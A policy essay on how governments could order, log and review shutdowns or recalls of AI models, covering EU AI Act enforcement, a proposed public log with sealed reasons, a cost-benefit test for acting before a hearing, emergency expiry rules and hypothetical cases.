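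Safety Gate would still be an incomplete model for logging AI shutdowns. It serves consumers, who mainly need to know whether to stop using a product. An entry does not normally include the manufacturer's defence or the result of an appeal. Authorities can also have an alert withdrawn if it turns out to be unjustified. Withdrawal is fair to the manufacturer, but it removes evidence of the mistake that someone studying the authority's record would want to see.

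### How the Commission can recall a model

The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can proceed in stages:

1. It asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a large-scale danger that the Act calls a systemic risk, it evaluates the model itself.
3. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make its promises binding.
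4. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, figures given by Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Under Article 93, the Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A recall is the most drastic measure, yet the article requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. The general EU principle of proportionality should stop the Commission from recalling a model when a less drastic measure would be enough, but a developer would have to rely on a court to apply it.

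The word "request" also leaves some doubt about when a developer can sue. The EU's courts can annul measures that have binding legal effects. A request backed by a fine looks binding, so a developer should not have to disobey and wait for the fine before suing. Suing would not automatically suspend the measure, so the developer would have to ask the court for a stay.

Article 94 gives model developers the same rights as Article 18, with any necessary adjustments. If the Commission had faced the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards on 12 June 2026, a prior hearing period of ten working days would have lasted until 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the US order. An official who believed the danger was real would surely have claimed urgency to avoid that delay. But Anthropic would still have been entitled to the exact grounds from the start and to a hearing as soon as possible.

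It is also unclear what recalling an open-weight model would involve. The Act defines the recall of an AI system, which includes disabling it, but does not separately define the recall of a model. Article 93 does not specify what a developer would have to do about copies others have downloaded.

The AI Office can also withdraw or recall the systems for which it is now responsible, such as ChatGPT. If Italy wanted ChatGPT restricted under the AI Act today, its authority would have to ask the AI Office, which has up to four months to say whether it will act, about four times as long as the 2023 suspension lasted. The Garante would have more freedom under privacy law, because the GDPR still lets a national authority take urgent measures against a company based in another EU country, but only for up to three months.

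The omnibus also makes it clearer to companies when a case is over. Under *Article 75c*, the AI Office must formally close a proceeding if it finds no grounds for a decision of non-compliance, and cannot leave the matter open, as regulators sometimes do.

### The powers in use

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It first used these powers later that month, when it asked leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests followed a series of security incidents at AI companies. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients.

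After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers on 11 September to get their house in order and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

A dispute that month showed how much the Commission depends on developers for evidence. The Act requires them to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI had not filed a formal report about an incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it, so OpenAI may not have broken the rule.

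In mid-October the incidents were still the first test of the Commission's powers, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). No restriction, withdrawal or recall under the Act, by the Commission or a national authority, had become public by then. A recall of ChatGPT would be impossible to hide, but a national order against a little-known product could easily go unnoticed because Article 79 does not require anyone to announce it.

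## A combined log and appeal procedure, worked through

The EU's AI Act normally gives a company a hearing, though it does not require national bans to be announced. The June order against Anthropic became public within hours but ended before any court reviewed it. The new procedure below combines a fast order, a reliable public record and a prompt outside review. Its parts already exist elsewhere, but no government or company has adopted the whole procedure.

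Lawmakers are considering new shutdown powers. *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a bill that would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that California have a similar power. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that kill-switch proposals leave it unclear who decides, what the switch turns off and when using it is justified. Such proposals also need rules for what happens after a shutdown order.

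### From the order to the outcome

The deadlines all run from the moment the agency issues the order.

| Deadline | Step | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The order takes effect, and the agency gives the affected party its reasons | Emergency orders against US pilots |
| 6 hours | The agency enters the order in at least two public logs | Certificate Transparency |
| 2 days | The affected party can reply in writing | US pilot appeals |
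| 5 days | A reviewer decides whether the case was urgent | US pilot appeals |
| 14 days | The order lapses unless the agency gives new reasons and the reviewers agree to renew it | Italy's rule on urgent orders by the Garante's president |
| 28 days | The reviewers decide whether the order was right | US pilot appeals, which allow 60 days |
| 1 day after each ruling | The reviewers log the result | SCITT, which lets different parties add statements |

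The review body has five members whom the agency cannot appoint, pay or dismiss. One member rules on urgency and can narrow the order, and all five decide on renewals and the merits. They examine every order, even if nobody appeals, because a developer may prefer to negotiate. They also finish the case if the agency lifts the order early, because otherwise the agency could avoid review by withdrawing each order after three weeks.

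The operator of a dangerous system would achieve little by appealing just to gain time, because an appeal doesn't suspend the order. If the operator withholds evidence, the reviewers can assume it is unfavourable, as judges can in pilot cases. A ruling that suspends the order takes effect only after 24 hours, which lets the agency ask the full body to block it. This delay matters because even a week's stay can decide a case, as Alegeus's dispute with DigiCert showed.

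Stores and agent registries could adopt the same steps in their contracts, but there are too many account bans to give each one a full review.

### What an entry contains

Suppose a national cyber agency restricts Heron 3.1, an imaginary hosted model. Its log entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Order number, and any order it replaces | 2027-04; replaces none |
| Who decided, and who must carry it out | The cyber agency; Heron's developer |
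| Measure and reach | Restriction to approved security testers, worldwide |
| Start and expiry | 1 March 2027, 14:00 UTC; 15 March 2027, 14:00 UTC |
| Legal basis and type of danger | The section of the statute; help with attacks on industrial equipment |
| Why there was no prior hearing | Criminals may already be using the flaw |
| What would end the order | A repair that blocks the technique in the agency's tests |
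| Similar systems left running | Tests under way; names sealed |
| Sealed reasons | The hash; opens on 30 May 2027; sealed because the flaw is unrepaired |
| How to appeal | Address and deadline |

Objections, corrections and rulings get their own entries with the same order number.

Officials may fill these fields with stock phrases, as many platforms do under the Digital Services Act. The reviewers can check whether the same text would fit an order against a different system. If it would, they send it back, and the order lapses on day 5 unless the agency supplies something more specific. Officials will eventually learn which phrases pass, but an agency that issues only a few orders a year will find it hard to hide a weak case behind them.

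### Sealed reasons

A sealed entry lets an agency commit itself to its reasons without revealing them. It works as follows:

1. The agency writes its reasons and generates a random value 32 bytes long.
2. It joins the random value to the text and hashes the result.
3. It publishes the hash in the log and gives the text and random value to the reviewers. The affected party gets them too, unless that would itself be dangerous.
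4. On the opening date, the reviewers publish the text and the random value.
5. Anyone can join the two, hash them and check that the result matches the hash in the log.

Without the random value, outsiders might guess the text. Suppose the agency uses standard wording, and the reasons could concern any of 1,000 known types of flaw in any of 100 models. That makes 100,000 possible texts, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second. The random value gives each text 2^256 possible hashes, far more than any computer could try.

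In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Frankle, Park and colleagues designed a similar system for secret US surveillance orders. For very sensitive secrets, they suggest a method that would hide the text even from someone with unlimited computing power.

A sealed log entry, like any other, cannot prove that the reasons in it are true. Sealing also doesn't stop an agency from sealing several explanations and later opening only the most flattering one. The procedure therefore allows one sealed text per order, requires the agency to number any additions, and requires the original text and every addition to be opened.

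Records can also stay sealed after the need for secrecy has passed. Frankle and colleagues cite a federal judge, Stephen Smith, who found that courts often forget to unseal surveillance orders. Smith proposed a public cover sheet for each order, listing details such as the type of crime and the length of the seal. For AI shutdowns, the reviewers would unseal the text on the date given in the log unless the agency persuaded them to extend the seal.

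Even a sparse entry could tip off an attacker. Frankle and colleagues suggest publishing fewer details, or letting a judge sign as an unnamed member of a group of courts. Hiding the name of a popular hosted model would achieve little because its users would notice the shutdown. But if police are tracking a criminal group that runs several agents, an entry about one could prompt the group to move the others. The agency could seal the agent's name for up to 14 days, or revoke all the agents' credentials before logging any of the orders.

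### Orders that nobody logs

A developer has to obey an order at once, even if it isn't in the log yet, but should first check the agency's digital signature, which takes seconds. Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures for about a year to keep an eavesdropping scheme going. Someone could similarly forge a shutdown order to take a competitor's model offline.

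If the agency hasn't logged the order after six hours, the developer can log the signed copy. If there is still no entry after 48 hours, the order stops being binding. The reviewers warn the agency beforehand, and if the logs are down, a copy filed with the reviewers counts as an entry. A careless official could still let a dangerous system come back online, but the agency could issue and log a new order within minutes.

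Frankle and colleagues' design is stricter because a company hands over data only after matching the order to a log entry. They acknowledge that no technology can expose an agency and a company that agree to log nothing. As a fallback, judges would check the log before accepting the data as evidence. Courts could similarly refuse to enforce any promise that a developer made to get an unlogged order lifted.

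Informal requests are harder to log because there is no order to record. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the Trump administration had not published its framework for AI models by mid-October, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. A statute could require agencies to log informal requests too, but the requirement would be hard to enforce for phone calls.

### The arithmetic of delay

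Whether to act before a hearing depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *h* the harm per day that the order prevents if it is, and *c* the cost per day of a needless shutdown. Acting first is better when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

US courts weigh preliminary injunctions in a similar way. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote that a judge should "minimize the costs of being mistaken" and gave a formula of the same form. The formula can include harm to third parties, so *c* should cover customers' losses as well as the developer's. Posner cautioned that judges usually cannot put numbers on these factors.

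Suppose there is a 20% chance (*p*) that criminals are using Heron's flaw. If they are, the order prevents $20 million of harm a day (*h*). If they aren't, it costs the developer and its customers $2 million a day (*c*). The expected daily cost of waiting is 0.2 × $20 million, or $4 million. The expected daily cost of acting first is 0.8 × $2 million, or $1.6 million, so the agency should act first. This holds as long as *p* is above *c* / (*h* + *c*), which is about 9% here.

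A faster review doesn't change which choice is better, but it makes either mistake cheaper. The June order lasted 18 days, while an NTSB judge has five days to rule on a claimed emergency:

| Choice before the review | Expected cost of error, 5 days | Expected cost of error, 18 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shut Heron down | $8 million | $28.8 million |
| Leave it running | $20 million | $72 million |

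Cutting the review from 18 days to five therefore saves an expected $20.8 million if the agency acts first and the reviewer is always right. Suppose instead that the reviewer gets 10% of cases wrong in each direction on day 5, and a fuller review corrects the mistakes on day 18. Restoring dangerous systems then costs an expected $5.2 million and keeping safe ones offline costs $2.1 million, which reduces the saving to about $13.5 million. The fast review is worthwhile unless the reviewer is wrong more than about 29% of the time.

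*h* should include only the harm that the order prevents. The UK government rejected a national kill switch partly because dangerous models might remain available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). If criminals could do 90% of the damage with other models, *h* would fall to $2 million. The expected daily cost of waiting would then be $400,000, so the agency should hold a hearing first.

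The formula leaves out irreversible harm, such as deaths. A developer can switch a model back on after a shutdown, so an agency may reasonably act at a lower probability when lives are at risk. The formula also gives every day the same weight, although an attacker may do all the damage in the first hour and customers may leave for good in the second week of a shutdown. Finally, it leaves out deterrence. The threat of a quick shutdown may make developers more careful, but it may also discourage them from reporting flaws.

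Lawmakers could instead set a minimum level of harm. Anthropic's draft bill would allow a judge in Washington to halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A minimum would make it harder for officials to exaggerate a minor danger, though a developer has an obvious interest in setting it this high. But the Heron flaw would do $360 million of damage in 18 days, so the agency might have to leave the model running even though the expected costs favour a shutdown.

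Officials may also underestimate *c* because they don't bear it. In Posner's case, the company that won the injunction had to post a $5 million bond to cover losses if the injunction proved wrong. An agency could similarly pay compensation, up to a cap, when the reviewers find that it had no reasonable basis for an order. Without a cap, officials might be too worried about the payout to stop a dangerous system.

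### Expiry and renewal

Emergency measures tend to outlast emergencies. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposed a way to prevent this when governments detain people after a terrorist attack. The executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would need 60% support, the following two 70%, and any further extension 80%. Ackerman argues that a simple majority is not enough for repeated renewals because a governing party can use an emergency to win elections.

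The United States has tried a weaker approach. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* describes the three main safeguards in the 1976 Act: an emergency ended after a year unless renewed, Congress could end it without the president's signature, and Congress would consider doing so every six months. All three have disappointed:

- **Expiry:** Every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the emergency declared over the Iran hostage crisis in 1979, and about 40 emergencies were in force in January 2025, according to Little (2025).
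- **Termination:** A Supreme Court decision in 1983 broke this check, as Dayton, in *There's Bipartisan Consensus on Reforming the National Emergency System*, explains. Both houses have voted to overturn President Trump's tariffs on Canada, but without the majorities needed to defeat a veto (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the votes).
- **Six-monthly review:** In practice, Congress treats the vote as optional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*.

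An expiry date is therefore a weak check if the official who issued the order can also renew it. In the AI procedure, three of the five reviewers must approve the renewal on day 14. If they uphold the order on day 28, it lasts until day 90. Extending it another 90 days requires four votes, and the agency must explain what it has learned since the last renewal. The agency also cannot reissue the same order under a new number without new evidence. The *Article One Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill, similarly limits the president's power to redeclare an emergency that Congress has not approved within 30 days.

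Ackerman's scheme suits panics, which fade, but a flaw in a model may be as dangerous after six months as on the first day. The agency can therefore keep a justified restriction in place after day 180, but only through the ordinary procedure, with a prior hearing and no claim of urgency.

Outside approval may still change less than reformers hope. When senators proposed requiring Congress to approve national emergencies, the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most of them, though the requirement might make emergencies fewer or shorter, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019).

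### Reviewers who defer

Reviewers may be reluctant to overrule officials who warn of a disaster. During the first months of fast pilot appeals, no one who contested an emergency obtained a stay. But deference isn't inevitable. *The Pandemic Constitution* (Abiri and Guidi, 2021) discusses courts that resisted emergency measures during the pandemic as well as courts that deferred to them.

Reviewers can also lose their independence by relying on technical advisers who aren't independent themselves. They might turn to CAISI, the US government's AI safety centre, which is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. But its staff were recently asked to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The review body should therefore be able to hire its own testers.

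Ackerman proposes that opposition parties hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee an emergency, and that these committees have immediate access to all the government's documents. Such a committee could read every sealed text about an AI shutdown and publish a yearly report on the reviewers' record. Its members would have a political motive to find mistakes, but also a reason not to leak anything that could help an attacker.

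### Who may appeal

The developer can always appeal. Customers' interests may differ from the developer's, so they can also appeal if they show a specific loss. To keep the case manageable, the reviewers combine customers' appeals and let one representative argue for them. Customers receive a summary of the reasons for the decision, with the dangerous details removed.

People who asked for a shutdown and were refused can also appeal. Otherwise, reviewers would hear only complaints that agencies do too much. Developers also have reasons to delay acting. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced AI models, lists harm to the company and coordination problems among the obstacles.

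A request for a shutdown has to name the system and include evidence, such as a test that others can repeat. The agency answers within three days if the request credibly describes an immediate danger, and otherwise within a month. It logs each refusal but seals the details of any unrepaired flaw. On appeal, the reviewers can order the agency to reconsider and give better reasons, but they cannot shut the system down, because they lack the agency's staff and intelligence reports. Campaigners or competitors may flood the agency with requests, so the reviewers can dismiss a repeated request that contains no new evidence.

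### Three hypothetical orders

**A hijacked agent.** At 14:00 on a Tuesday, a registry learns that an attacker has taken over a travel company's booking agent and is spending $50,000 an hour. It revokes the agent's credential immediately. Hotels that refresh their revocation lists every five minutes may accept the agent until 14:05, which could cost about $4,000 more. The registry then logs the revocation, and hotels use the recorded time to find suspicious bookings. The travel company agrees with the decision and gets a new credential for a clean agent on Wednesday. The reviewers confirm from the file that the case was urgent. The procedure has placed very little burden on anyone involved.

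The cyber agency restricts Heron 3.1 after its testers get the model to write code that can damage water pumps. The developer replies that two other models produce similar code and that most of its customers use Heron for translation. On day 5, the reviewer keeps the block on industrial code but allows the model's other uses to resume. This works only if the developer has already built a way to switch off one function separately. On day 14, three reviewers renew the narrower order because the developer's new filter still fails one test in ten. The filter passes on day 26, and the agency lifts the order.

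The reviewers still rule on day 28. They find that the flaw was real and urgent but the original restriction was too broad. They record both findings in the log, because calling the order simply "upheld" or "overturned" would be misleading. The translation customers lost five days of service instead of 26.

**A politically motivated order.** A week before an election, a minister shuts down a chatbot whose developer has criticised the government. The log entry cites "foreign influence", and the sealed text is two paragraphs long and contains no evidence. The reviewers can see this on the first day, and the minister can't secretly improve the text later. If the reviewer took the full five days, the chatbot would return only one day before the vote, because suspending a shutdown order takes effect 24 hours after the ruling. When the agency has offered no evidence, the reviewer should be able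 to rule within hours so that the system can return the next day.

A more careful minister would have looked for a real flaw to cite, since nearly every model has one. The reviewers could then have asked why similar models with the same flaw were still running. But if the minister had chosen the reviewers, or had persuaded the developer by phone to withdraw the chatbot, the procedure would probably not have restored it before the election.
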